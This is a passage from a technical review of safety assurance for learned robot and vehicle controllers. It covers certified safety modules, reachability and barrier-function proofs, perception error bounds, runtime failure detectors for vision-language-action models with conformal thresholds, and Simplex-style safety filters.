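Even the stronger version limits only the share of the volume that is unsafe, but the risk depends on how often the robot encounters the unsafe part. The paper's bound on the violation rate multiplies the 0.5% by the certified volume and by a factor for how unevenly the robot visits its input space. If the robot visits some region at 50 times the average density, the bound for the indoor task with the custom controller is about 20%. The real factor could be far higher because neighbouring lidar rays usually measure similar distances,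 so the robot's readings fill only a tiny part of an 11-dimensional box.

A true proof may well be possible here. The safety module has 64 units, against 300 in each ACAS Xu network, although it has more inputs. Marzari and colleagues used a conventional verifier to check the two cases in their main results where ε-ProVe had declared an entire region safe, and it confirmed both. A sound tool could also check FEARL's certified boxes. If it confirmed them, a proof covering every input would replace the statistical statement about volume.

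### What the sensors have to show

The rules only help if the sensor readings are right. The team tested FEARL on a Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with a lidar, in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, and collided in 28% of episodes without it. It reached its goal in 61% of episodes either way. The difference in collisions is probably real, but 18 episodes without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of 15%.

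Properly calibrated sensors are not enough for the guarantees to carry over, although Corsi and colleagues conclude that they are. If a lidar ray returns no valid reading, the software assigns it 3 metres, the longest distance the module accepts. A shiny surface that reflects the laser away would look like open floor, and no rule would apply. Treating a missing reading as an obstacle would be safer but might stop the robot whenever a ray dropped out.

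The software also averages each ray's readings over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. If someone puts a foot in front of the robot where there was open space, the average stays above 20 centimetres until the old readings have left the averaging window, which takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. During that time the certificate is valid for the averaged readings the module receives, but not for the actual distance to the foot.

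Narrow obstacles cause a problem even when every reading is correct. The 11 rays are 18 degrees apart, and the rule against driving forward applies only when three neighbouring rays are short. At a distance of 20 centimetres, an obstacle has to be about 12 centimetres wide to shorten all three. A table leg 5 centimetres wide, straight ahead, would shorten only the middle ray. The robot could keep driving towards it without breaking any of the five rules, and the shield, which checks the same rules, would not intervene. The team could fix this by applying the rule when even one ray is short, but the shield would then intervene more often.

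The rules can also contradict each other. If obstacles are within 20 centimetres on both the left and the right, one rule forbids turning left or driving forward and another forbids turning right or driving forward. The robot has no other actions, so neither the module nor the shield can choose a permitted one. Adding a stop action would solve this. Someone can spot the conflict by reading the rules together, but testing the network in open space would not reveal it.

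Many dangers don't appear in such readings. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't cover a glass placed too near the edge of a table, because recognising that danger requires the camera image. A detector for dangers like this would itself be a learned network, so FEARL suits hazards that an instrument can measure directly, such as distance, position or force.

For those hazards, a few lines of ordinary code could check each action against the rules without a certificate. But by certifying the module, developers learn before deployment where it already obeys the rules and where it will need correcting. This matters more for robots with continuous movements and many constraints, because finding a safe replacement action can be slow.

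Each of these rules covers only a single decision. The indoor robot chooses an action every quarter of a second in simulation, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 35 centimetres in that time. The person could be half a metre away when the robot correctly decides to drive forward, and come within 15 centimetres before it decides again. Ruling that out requires a proof about how the robot and the people around it move over time.

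## Proving that the whole machine stays safe

A network can obey a rule at every decision and still steer a machine into harm, because safety depends on where the whole sequence of decisions leads. The timing of those decisions can alone determine whether the machine meets a safety requirement. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with an inverted pendulum, a ball balanced on the end of a rod. The controller has half a second to bring the rod within one radian of upright. Three verification tools proved that it succeeds from every permitted starting position when the network updates the motor 20 times a second. A fourth tool analyzed the same network and pendulum but assumed continuous updates, and it found a starting position from which the rod arrives too late.

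### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis computes every state the machine could enter. It starts from the set X₀ of all permitted starting states and works forward one step at a time:

X(t+1) ⊇ {f(x, u(x), w) : x in X(t), w in W}.

Here u(x) is the controller's action in state x, W is the set of possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and f gives the next state. If none of the sets up to step T contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe through that step.

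The exact sets of reachable states soon have complicated shapes, so tools enclose them in simpler ones, such as boxes. A box that is too large still contains every reachable state, so the tool won't miss a danger, but it also carries the extra states into the next step. Suppose a robot is up to 1 metre off its path and corrects half the deviation at every step. If x is the deviation and u = −x/2 is the correction, the next deviation is x + u, and after ten steps the robot is within a millimetre of the path. A tool that bounds x and u separately puts x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so it bounds their sum between −1.5 and 1.5. This bound grows by half at every step and reaches 58 metres after ten, because the separate bounds don't record that u always has the opposite sign to x.

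*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this error by analysing many steps together, which preserves the link between each later state and the starting state. If the result is still too loose, the tool splits the set, either at the start or partway through the run. The paper tests the tool on discrete-time versions of 12 problems from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for such tools. The required property held in eight of them. The new tool proved this for six of the eight, and the best earlier tool proved it for five.

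The 2026 competition reused the previous year's benchmarks because several were still open. Four of them show the range of difficulty.

| Problem | State variables | Time covered | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor holding its altitude | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, one in 33 seconds and the other in 58 minutes |
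| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | One tool proved it, for starting ranges cut to 40% of their size |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

On the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set computed by one tool grew explosively. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, a speed limit that varies nonlinearly with distance. The cart problem is hard because its controller acts 50 times a second, so errors can build up over 500 decisions.

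These controllers are tiny, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. All of them receive quantities such as position and speed directly instead of estimating them from camera images. Developers may be able to make controllers easier to verify by training them differently. On a navigation task, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states at a time.

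### Barrier functions

Another kind of proof avoids following sets through time. Engineers look for a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. For a given controller, h is a barrier certificate if its rate of change satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

everywhere in the region, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The machine may approach the edge, but more and more slowly, and at the edge h can't fall any further. A machine that starts inside the region therefore stays there indefinitely.

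A control barrier function requires only that a suitable action exists in every state:

max over u of dh/dt(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

A program can then replace an unsafe action from any controller, learned or not, with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality.

Take a car at speed v, a distance d from a stationary obstacle, that can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), which is 10 metres at 10 m/s. A suitable barrier function is the distance left over after stopping, h = d − v²/10. If the car brakes at u, then dh/dt = −v(1 − u/5). With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

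u ≥ 5(1 − h/v).

At 10 m/s, the car does not need to brake when it is 20 metres from the obstacle. At 15 metres it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres it has to brake at the full 5 m/s².

### The assumption about perception

That calculation uses the true distance, but the car only has an estimate. If the estimate can be wrong by up to 2 metres, a reported gap of 12 metres might really be 10, so the car has to start full braking at a reported 12 metres. The proof then holds only while the error is at most 2 metres. If the car overestimates the gap by 3 metres, it starts full braking 9 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 3 m/s.

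Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this reasoning to other machines. If x̂ is the estimated state and ε the largest possible error, the action has to satisfy

dh/dt(x̂, u) − ε(K₁ + K₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The constants K₁ and K₂ reflect how quickly the terms of the inequality change with the state. The margin grows with the size of the action, because a forceful action based on a wrong estimate can do more damage. If ε is too large, there may be no action that satisfies the inequality. Engineers often let the program violate the inequality slightly, at a penalty, so that it always returns an answer, but the guarantee lapses whenever a violation occurs.

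The 2-metre figure doesn't come from the mathematics, because no formula identifies which pixels show a pedestrian or gives the image a camera will record in a given physical state. Researchers therefore assume a bound on the error, model the errors statistically, or replace the camera with a learned simulator.

### Assuming a bound

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error bound from data. A pretrained vision network and a small learned network reduce each camera image to a few numbers that should depend on the robot's state in a simple way. The team measures how far the numbers deviate from that relationship in calibration images and fits a curve above the deviations. A planner then computes a tube around the intended path, wide enough to allow for any error below the curve, and keeps the tube clear of obstacles. It also favours routes where the camera is more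 accurate.

In 750 simulated runs of a car steered from overhead images, about 12 (1.6%) broke a constraint, compared with 6.5% when the planner assumed perfect perception. The theorem rules out all violations if its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption was probably false in those 12 runs. One assumption is that the errors stay below the error curve, and it may well have failed, since the fitting procedure lets some data points lie above the curve. Leeman and colleagues say the curve is most reliable near the conditions in the calibration data.

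A bound can also change from moment to moment. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on robust barrier functions, describes a tracked robot driving on a raised platform from which it could fall. The certainty of its camera-based position estimates varied as it drove. One filter with adjustable margins became unsafe, while a version with fixed margins stayed safe but made the robot brake earlier and stray further from its path.

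Some methods have weaker requirements for the error bound. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) requires a bound only in a small backup region, which for a camera might be a place with many distinctive visual features. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that when errors fall between two thresholds, the machine may leave the original safe region but remains within a somewhat larger one.

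None of this helps with an obstacle that the network misses entirely. The car then has no distance estimate at all, rather than one that is wrong by 2 metres, and it keeps driving at 10 m/s. The robotaxi that ignored the rear half of an articulated bus falls between these two cases, because it had a distance estimate, but the estimate was wrong by most of the rear half's length.

### Modelling the errors statistically

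A statistical model of perception can account for missed obstacles. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) study automatic braking in a driving simulator, where a standard object detector, YOLO11, reports whether an obstacle is ahead. They divide the car's possible states into cells and use labelled images to estimate how often the detector succeeds in each. Each estimate is an interval, such as 90% to 97%, to allow for limited data and differences within the cell. A program called a model checker then calculates how low the probability of avoiding a crash could be, given these intervals and a model of the car's motion.

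The team proves that, with high probability, this figure doesn't overstate the car's safety. In their experiments it was conservative, unlike the figures from simpler methods. The guarantee is about a probability, so crashes are still possible, and it applies to conditions like those in the data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model of perception for each environmental condition because a single model gave very imprecise results.

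Whether a model treats misses in successive frames as independent can matter more than the width of the intervals. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, and the car crashes if it misses five in a row. If the misses are independent, the car crashes once in 100,000 approaches. If a condition such as low sun hides the obstacle in one frame and always persists through the next four, the car crashes once in ten approaches.

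### Replacing the camera with a learned simulator

The third option is to train a network that generates an image from the machine's state, then verify the generator, the controller and the dynamics as one system. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. They divided starting distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. Their tool first runs simulations to look for crashes. It then calculates which states the car could reach from the start and, where that estimate is too loose, also works backwards from a crash to find the states that could lead to it.

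With an existing grayscale image generator, the tool proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes in the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. The controller couldn't have avoided most of the crashes, because in roughly 32% of the starting states even full braking from the first moment, at about 7.9 m/s², would be too late.

The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but those images are poor. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they scored 0.449 against images from the driving simulator, which the team used in place of a real camera. The team's own generator for colour images scored 0.823. This generator also describes variation in the scene using physical quantities with stated ranges, so a reader can tell which conditions a proof covers. But the colour version of the analysis still had 1,825 undecided cells after 550 hours on a high-end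 graphics chip, nearly all because the tool had not reached them yet.

More accurate perception can also be harder to verify. The colour test used a small convolutional network to estimate the distance, with an average error of 0.38 metres. An attention-based network of the size used in the original benchmark had an error of 0.17 metres, but in ten hours of computing the tool proved only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 with the small network.

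In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) simplify the problem by generating exactly one image for each state. They argue that generators with random inputs make verifiers consider many images no camera would produce. In a cart-and-pole task, their method of splitting the set of starting states reduced the undecided portion from 21.88% to 8.18%, and vision caused most of the remaining looseness in the analysis. The resulting claim is narrower, however, because using one image per state leaves out changes in lighting.

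Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their simulator to the camera. To apply the proof to a real car, someone would have to bound the difference between simulated and real images, or between the distances the network estimates from them, as the 2-metre assumption does.

### Dividing the proof between modules

Nobody can analyse a camera, a network with billions of parameters and a car's dynamics in a single calculation. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the work. Each module comes with a contract that states what it guarantees and under what assumptions. For the braking car at 10 m/s, the contracts might be:

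- **Perception:** in daylight, the reported distance to an obstacle is within 2 metres of the true one.
- **Planning:** if the reported distance is that accurate, the planner requests full braking by the time the reported gap falls to 12 metres.
- **Control:** on a dry road, a request for full braking slows the car at 5 m/s² or more.

Together, the contracts imply that the car stops in time in daylight on a dry road. If a developer replaces the perception network, only the first contract needs new evidence.

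The logic is sound, but it covers only the interactions written into the contracts. These three don't mention delay. If each module takes a tenth of a second, the car travels 3 metres before it starts to brake, more than the whole allowance for range error. Hard braking also tips the car's nose down and shifts the camera's image. If engineers tested the camera only at a steady speed, the distance error could exceed 2 metres during braking, when the car relies on the distance estimate. In both cases, each module could still pass its own tests.

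Zheng and colleagues point to failures in how modules prioritize and coordinate, such as when a planner weighs clearing a junction against stopping for a pedestrian. They propose contracts under which modules also share information about uncertainty and competing objectives.

### Learned barriers and harms without a formula

Finding a barrier function by hand is easy for a braking car but very hard for a humanoid with dozens of joints. A neural network can be trained to represent h instead. Training penalises the network wherever a sampled state violates the barrier condition. A verifier then searches for violations between the samples, and any it finds become new training data. If the verifier eventually proves the condition for every state in the region, the learned h is as valid as one found by hand. Without that proof, h may still violate the condition somewhere, however well it has been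 tested. The proof is harder than bounding the network's output alone, because it also involves the slope of h and the machine's dynamics.

For a spill, even the state is hard to write down. An engineer would need variables for the liquid's surface, the tilt of the mug and perhaps the grip of each finger. Latent-space safety analysis uses a world model, which compresses camera images into a vector z, called the latent state, and predicts how an action changes it. People label images that show a spill, and a classifier learns a score ℓ(z) that is negative for spills. The safety value of a state is then

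V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over u of V(z′)},

where z′ is the latent state that the model predicts after action u. V is the worst score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A mug may still be full when V turns negative, because it is tipping too fast for the arm to recover. This extends reachability to harms that people can recognise but not define.

In practice the world model, the classifier and usually V itself are all learned, so the result is an unproven estimate. The bias towards success that *MiraBench* found in world models would make V too high, and the robot would treat a slipping mug as safe.

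### Can deterministic proof scale?

He and colleagues think deterministic proof, which must establish safety in every possible scenario, is the wrong goal for machines in open environments. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables, and bounds loose enough to cover all of them make the machine too cautious to be useful. Despite decades of work, no complex safety-critical field has successfully adopted such proofs. They also object that proofs based on reachable sets and barrier functions rely on explicit assumptions about the environment. They would rather prove that the failure rate is below a threshold.

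The grayscale braking result illustrates their first point. The computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics chip for two variables, distance and speed. Adding one pedestrian's position and velocity at the same resolution would multiply the number of cells by 100 million and increase the computing time to about 100 billion hours.

But tools don't have to use a uniform grid, and one of them took 33 seconds on the 12-variable quadrotor. Progress is also fast, and the cells that the best method of 2025 couldn't settle were all settled a year later. A deterministic proof also has an advantage over a failure rate, because it doesn't depend on how often each scenario occurs. If the range error stays below 2 metres, the car stops in time whether the obstacle is common or has never been seen before, and whether it got there by accident or was put there by an attacker.

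The sceptics are right that nobody will prove an unconditional statement about an open environment, since that would require a complete list of what can happen in it. More computing power won't supply the list. But a conditional proof is still worth having, and it can serve the probabilistic approach. If the car can crash only when an assumption fails, then

probability of a crash ≤ probability that at least one assumption fails.

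Developers can measure range errors on every drive by comparing the camera's readings with those of a more accurate sensor, but crashes are too rare to count. They would still need drives that represent future use, and they would have to count every missed obstacle as an error of more than 2 metres.

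## Detecting in operation that the controller is failing

A conditional safety proof applies to a car only while its assumptions are true, so something has to check them during the drive. A runtime monitor raises an alarm when the system may be unsafe. It computes a score from what it observes and compares the score with a threshold. It can track the operating conditions, the controller's input or uncertainty, or the progress of the task.

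### What a monitor can watch

The simplest monitor checks whether the machine is still inside its operational design domain. It uses the machine's map position, its speed, the time of day and readings from instruments such as a rain sensor, and its score is the distance from each limit. Engineers set the alarm thresholds during design. Dietterich recommends putting a safety margin around every known hazard and fitting sensors that detect when the machine enters that margin. Such a check might have stopped the Waymo that a routing error sent onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, because the car's position was enough to reveal the error. Deep water and fog are harder to check for, since detecting them usually depends on a camera.

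Other monitors check for unfamiliar input, using either the camera image or, more often, the controller's internal features, which are a list of numbers that its network condenses the image into. One score is the distance from the new input x to the nearest training example. Another is −log P(x), where P is a probability distribution fitted to the training data, so that rare inputs score high. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses random network distillation, which trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose parameters are random and fixed. The training data come only from successful runs. The copy is accurate on inputs similar to its training data and poor on others, so the size of the mismatch between the two networks' outputs serves as the score.

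A monitor can also measure how uncertain the controller is about what to do. Many robot controllers generate their actions partly at random, so the monitor can sample several action chunks for the same images and compare them. Römer and colleagues measure the entropy of these samples, which is low when they fall into a few tight groups and rises when they scatter. Variance would be misleading because it is also high when a robot could pass an obstacle on either side and produces two very different plans that are both fine.

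*SAFE* (2025) reports that generating ten chunks instead of one makes Physical Intelligence's π0 model 1.5 times slower and its π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids this slowdown by comparing the overlapping parts of successive chunks, which the robot has computed anyway, and combines the result with a score for unfamiliar features. Some VLAs also attach a probability to each piece of their output, but in *SAFE*'s tests on a real robot, these probabilities separated failed runs from successful ones little better than chance.

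Finally, a monitor can look for signs that the task is going wrong. *SAFE* trains a small network on the VLA's internal features from successful and failed runs, and the network outputs a failure score at every step. The approach is promising because failing runs of quite different tasks produced similar features in some simulated tests.

### The limits of detecting unfamiliar inputs

Dietterich acknowledges that no method can guarantee to detect everything new. Distances between raw pixels are useless for detecting novelty, so monitors rely on learned features, and a network learns only the features that its training task requires. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six kinds of object and then showed it four others. The network placed most of the new images near the centre of the feature space, away from the known kinds, but it placed many inside the clusters of known objects. If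 a network gives a wheelchair the same features as a bicycle, any score computed from those features will be the same for both.

Training on far more varied images should help, because the network then has more features to tell a new vehicle apart from familiar ones. But developers can't test in advance whether it will tell an object nobody has thought of apart from familiar ones.

The opposite error is to raise an alarm about something new that the controller can handle. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that had learned to clean up spills with white and grey towels, and it sometimes still succeeded with a green one. An older clustering method that Römer and colleagues tested raised an alarm at nearly anything new and flagged 76% of successful runs.

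### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold that comes with a guarantee about false alarms. The developer collects n successful runs, records the highest score in each and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th score in the list, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and α is the share of successful runs in which the developer will accept a false alarm.

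With 50 successful runs and α = 10%, k is 46. If the next run is also a success, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It lies above the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. This bound holds for any distribution of scores. But α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 runs requires at least 999 successful runs to set the threshold. Many detectors use a version with a threshold that varies during the run, because normal scores change as a task proceeds.

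The argument requires the old runs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Scores from a new task, a different kitchen or an updated controller may be systematically higher or lower than those used to set the threshold.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured false alarm rates in simulation, using 14 splits of the data. With a threshold set for 20% false alarms, the average rate was 19% on familiar tasks and 37% on new ones. Even on familiar tasks, the rate exceeded 20% in six of the 14 splits, because the 20% limit is guaranteed only on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected.

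The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures. A monitor that assigned each run a random number would satisfy it at α = 10% but catch only about 10% of failures. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore use Learn-then-Test, which needs recordings of failures as well as successes. It tests many thresholds and accepts only those for which the data support both a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If none passes, the developer knows before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

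It could certify only modest targets. With false alarms limited to 20%, the highest detection target it could certify in at least half of the splits was 35%. With a 10% limit, it couldn't certify any target in half of the splits. The calibration sets contained only about 160 to 210 runs, so more data might support stronger targets. On new tasks, where the guarantee no longer applies, the false alarm rate stayed within the limit in five of the seven certified splits, and the detection rate met its target in four.

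### How well failure detectors work

Xu and colleagues train their detector only on successful runs, because failures are too varied to collect them all. For example, one robot that had to put a square on a peg dropped it early, dropped it late, failed to pick it up and left it tilted in several ways. FIPER, a detector from Römer and colleagues, also uses only successful runs. It raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the controller is also uncertain. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair, and compared it with a variant that raises an alarm when either condition is met. The last column of the table gives the average alarm time as a share of the maximum run length.

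| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Conformal, varying over the run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signs | Simpler rule, varying over the run | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either sign | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either sign | Simpler rule, varying over the run | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues treat the second row as their main result, but its simpler threshold has no conformal guarantee. The thresholds in the first row were meant to flag between 1% and 10% of successful runs. They flagged 16%, presumably because the team had changed the objects or starting positions in some of the test runs. Each detector also covered only one task, whereas a VLA may receive an instruction that nobody has calibrated a detector for.

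*SAFE* presents a failure detector designed to work on tasks it was not trained on. The team ran π0-FAST on a robot arm and recorded 30 successes and 30 failures in each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot. They repeatedly held out three random tasks for testing. On tasks used in training, the detector had an 87% chance of giving a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one, compared with 50% for guessing. On new tasks, the chance was only 64%. In simulation, the average for new tasks was 78%.

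These comparisons are easy to get wrong. One of the simulators stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failures continue to the time limit, so a detector could identify every failure from the run's length alone. *SAFE* removed this clue by cutting all runs of a task to the same length. With π0-FAST in that simulator, its detector flagged 40% of failures after the first step, when the robot had barely moved. It was probably recognising a difficult starting situation rather than a mistake. That is useful, but it would not help with a mug that slips halfway through the task.

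An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. Podolinsky and colleagues used a Gemini model to mark when the failure became apparent in video of each failed run, and counted an alarm only if it came by then. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run up to the failure. A network also trained on the aftermath may learn to recognise a mug on the floor instead of one about to fall. In their larger simulated test, the other ways of labelling the data reduced the detection score by 24% to 50% on average.

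That score is the average share of failures caught in time as the false alarm rate goes from 0% to 40%. On a real arm, VLA-TuG scored 47.6% on familiar tasks and 25.8% on new ones. A monitor that flagged runs at random in their first step would score 20%, so VLA-TuG was barely better than chance on new tasks. *SAFE*'s method scored 25.1% in the same test, and it scores higher than VLA-TuG if every failure is marked one second later. The gap is wider in simulation, where VLA-TuG scored 39.0% and *SAFE*'s method 30.1% on skills that were absent from training. *SAFECAST* (2026) also builds on *SAFE*, changing its training and calibration to cope better with distribution shift.

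### Using a second large model

A large vision-language model can also assess from the camera images whether the task is going well. It needs no recordings of the particular task, can describe the problem in words, and may recognise hazards such as hot water near a hand. Google DeepMind's planning model similarly stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near.

The main drawback is delay. Römer and colleagues call such monitors inherently slow and object that they raise an alarm only after an error is visible. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Looking Back to Move Forward* that using large models to check actions slows control loops, particularly when the robot carries a small computer. If a model takes two seconds to answer, an arm running at 50 actions a second carries out another 100 actions, and a car at 10 m/s travels 20 metres. By contrast, VLA-TuG adds about 0.12 milliseconds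 to a network call that takes 54 milliseconds.

Predicting the consequences of an action with a large world model can take longer still. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites 16 seconds per action for a model that predicts compressed features, and about four minutes for one that generates video. Those figures are for planning, which compares many candidate actions, so checking a single action should be faster. For now, a large model is better suited to detecting slow failures, such as packing the wrong item, than fast ones, such as a mug slipping.

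### How many alarms are real

Even a monitor with a tiny error rate can produce almost nothing but false alarms, because danger is much rarer than normal operation. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. In an hour, it makes 36,000 checks and raises 36 false alarms. If real danger comes once in 1,000 hours, the monitor raises about 36,000 false alarms for every correct one, even if it never misses a danger. A robotaxi that stopped for each alarm would stop every 100 seconds on average.

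Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. If a share p of runs end in failure, and the monitor flags a share D of the failures and a share F of the successes, then

share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

The share of alarms that are real can be much higher in published tests than it would be in service, because researchers need plenty of failures to study. In the larger simulated test by Podolinsky and colleagues, about 58% of runs failed. With a detection rate D of at least 35% and a false-alarm rate F of at most 20%, at least 71% of alarms are real. If the robot failed in only one run in 100, the same rates would guarantee only that at least 1.7% of alarms are real. Improving the controller therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real unless the monitor improves too.

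Filtering over time removes many false alarms. Suppose the monitor raises the alarm only after it finds a problem in three checks in a row. If false alarms are independent, three in a row occur about once in a billion checks, or once in 28,000 hours, and nearly all the remaining alarms are real. The filter delays a real alarm by two checks, or 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 2 metres. It may also miss a danger that the monitor detects only intermittently.

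In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, as missed obstacles do in low sun. If one spell of glare an hour lasts for three checks, it passes the filter and sets off a false alarm, and only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Filtering over more checks would remove short spells of glare but use up more of the warning time.

Römer and colleagues compared several ways of filtering failure scores. Using only the latest score flagged most successful runs as failures. Summing the scores over a sliding window of recent steps greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Summing every score since the start could improve accuracy but raised the alarm much later. This method worked mainly because failed runs last longer and so have larger totals, which makes it a poor way to predict failure.

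### Errors that look normal

All these monitors depend on some sign of trouble, and a confident error may not produce one. Suppose a robotaxi overlooks the rear half of an articulated bus, as one did. The street is inside the design domain, and the camera image resembles many others in the training data. The planned actions agree with each other, and the trip makes good progress until the impact. A detector that reads the controller's features has little evidence of the error if those features contain no trace of the rear half.

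Lowering the thresholds to catch such errors can cause many false alarms. FIPER's most sensitive variant caught every failure in its tests, but it also flagged 95% of successes. A separate sensor is a better defence where one exists, since a lidar may detect the side of the bus even when the camera network misses it. But a lidar can't detect that a mug contains hot water. Nobody knows how to set an upper limit on the share of failures that every monitor will miss, because these failures trigger no alarm and developers may learn of them only from the harm they cause.

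### Assuring a learned monitor

A learned monitor must itself be assured, and there is no established way to do this. Its false alarms are easy to count because normal operation is plentiful, but the dangers it misses are harder to count. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1% of dangers takes about 300 dangers without a miss. If a danger arises once per 1,000 hours, that requires about 300,000 hours of operation. A fleet of 4,000 cars could drive that long in a few days, but its developer would also have to find every danger the monitor had missed. Staging dangers on a test track is quicker, but the results may not apply to dangers that nobody thought to stage.

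Updating the controller can also make the evidence about a detector obsolete. A detector such as VLA-TuG reads the controller's internal features, which change when the controller is retrained. Retraining the detector takes about seven seconds, but gathering new evidence means encountering another 300 dangers, which takes as long as before.

Formal verification is of limited help, even for a small detector. VLA-TuG has 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% as many as the VLA it monitors, so a tool might eventually prove that its score exceeds the threshold for a given range of features. But nobody can specify which features correspond to a mug about to slip, and the features come from the large network that the detector is supposed to check.

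Zhong and colleagues, who work for a Chinese robotics company, use a learned model to predict the risk of each candidate action, then a fixed, rule-based shield to remove every action that breaks a constraint. The learned model can affect which permitted action the robot takes, but it can't permit one that the shield forbids, so no guarantee depends on it. This is sensible, since the risk predictor missed 14% of collisions in simulation. But the shield assumes that the robot's estimate of free space is right, and that estimate may itself come from a learned network.

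## What the machine does after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the machine can then do something safer. A car can brake or pull over, a robot arm can lock its joints, and either can ask a person for help. Engineers have to design this fallback and assure it like any other part of the machine.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The classic design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller, which can be a network that nobody can verify, does the normal work. A simple trusted controller stands by, and a switch selects which of them acts. The simple controller only has to keep the machine safe, so engineers can make it small enough to analyse.

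Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller keeps the machine safe from then on. In state x, the switch accepts the complex controller's action u only if

f(x, u, w) is in R for every disturbance w in W,

where f gives the next state. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. A machine that starts in R then stays safe, because every accepted action leads to a state from which the simple controller can still rescue it. The complex controller could produce random numbers without affecting this argument. The guarantee does depend on the simple controller, the switch and the estimate of x, and in a robotaxi that estimate comes from learned perception.

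### One step of a safety filter

A safety filter, or shield, leaves the learned controller in charge and replaces only the actions that fail the check. It replaces each one with the closest action that leads into R.

The car from the earlier braking example can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. It is travelling at 10 m/s, 10.8 metres from a stationary obstacle, and an action is chosen every tenth of a second. The learned controller proposes to hold the speed. The filter rejects this because the gap would be 9.8 metres at the next decision, while the car would still need 10 metres to stop. Braking at about 1 m/s² would leave both the gap and the stopping distance at about 9.8 metres. Anything gentler fails the check, so the filter sends the 1 m/s² command to the brakes.

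Simplex would have braked at the full 5 m/s² immediately. The filter makes the ride only slightly more comfortable here, because the car is now at the edge of R and has to brake fully from the next step on. Filters that use control barrier functions brake sooner and more gradually.

Filters can also make a robot fail at its task. The permitted action numerically closest to the one the controller proposed may not be useful. If a chair blocks a robot's way to a door, the closest safe alternative to driving forward may be to slow down and then stop, when the robot should go around the chair. This may partly explain why FEARL's shield made a VLA fail noticeably more often even though it replaced very few of the VLA's actions.

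For an arm with many joints and constraints, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which adds delay. The *VLALagBench* experiments showed how much an extra 100 milliseconds can hurt performance, and a filter that added that much delay could do similar damage even if it never changed an action.

### Safe now, trapped later

At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop, so at 9 metres from the obstacle it is certain to crash, even though it will not hit anything in the next tenth of a second. A filter that checked only for a collision before the next decision would let the car hold its speed until the gap was about a metre. Basing R on the stopping distance prevents this, since a state belongs to R only if the car can still avoid a crash from there.

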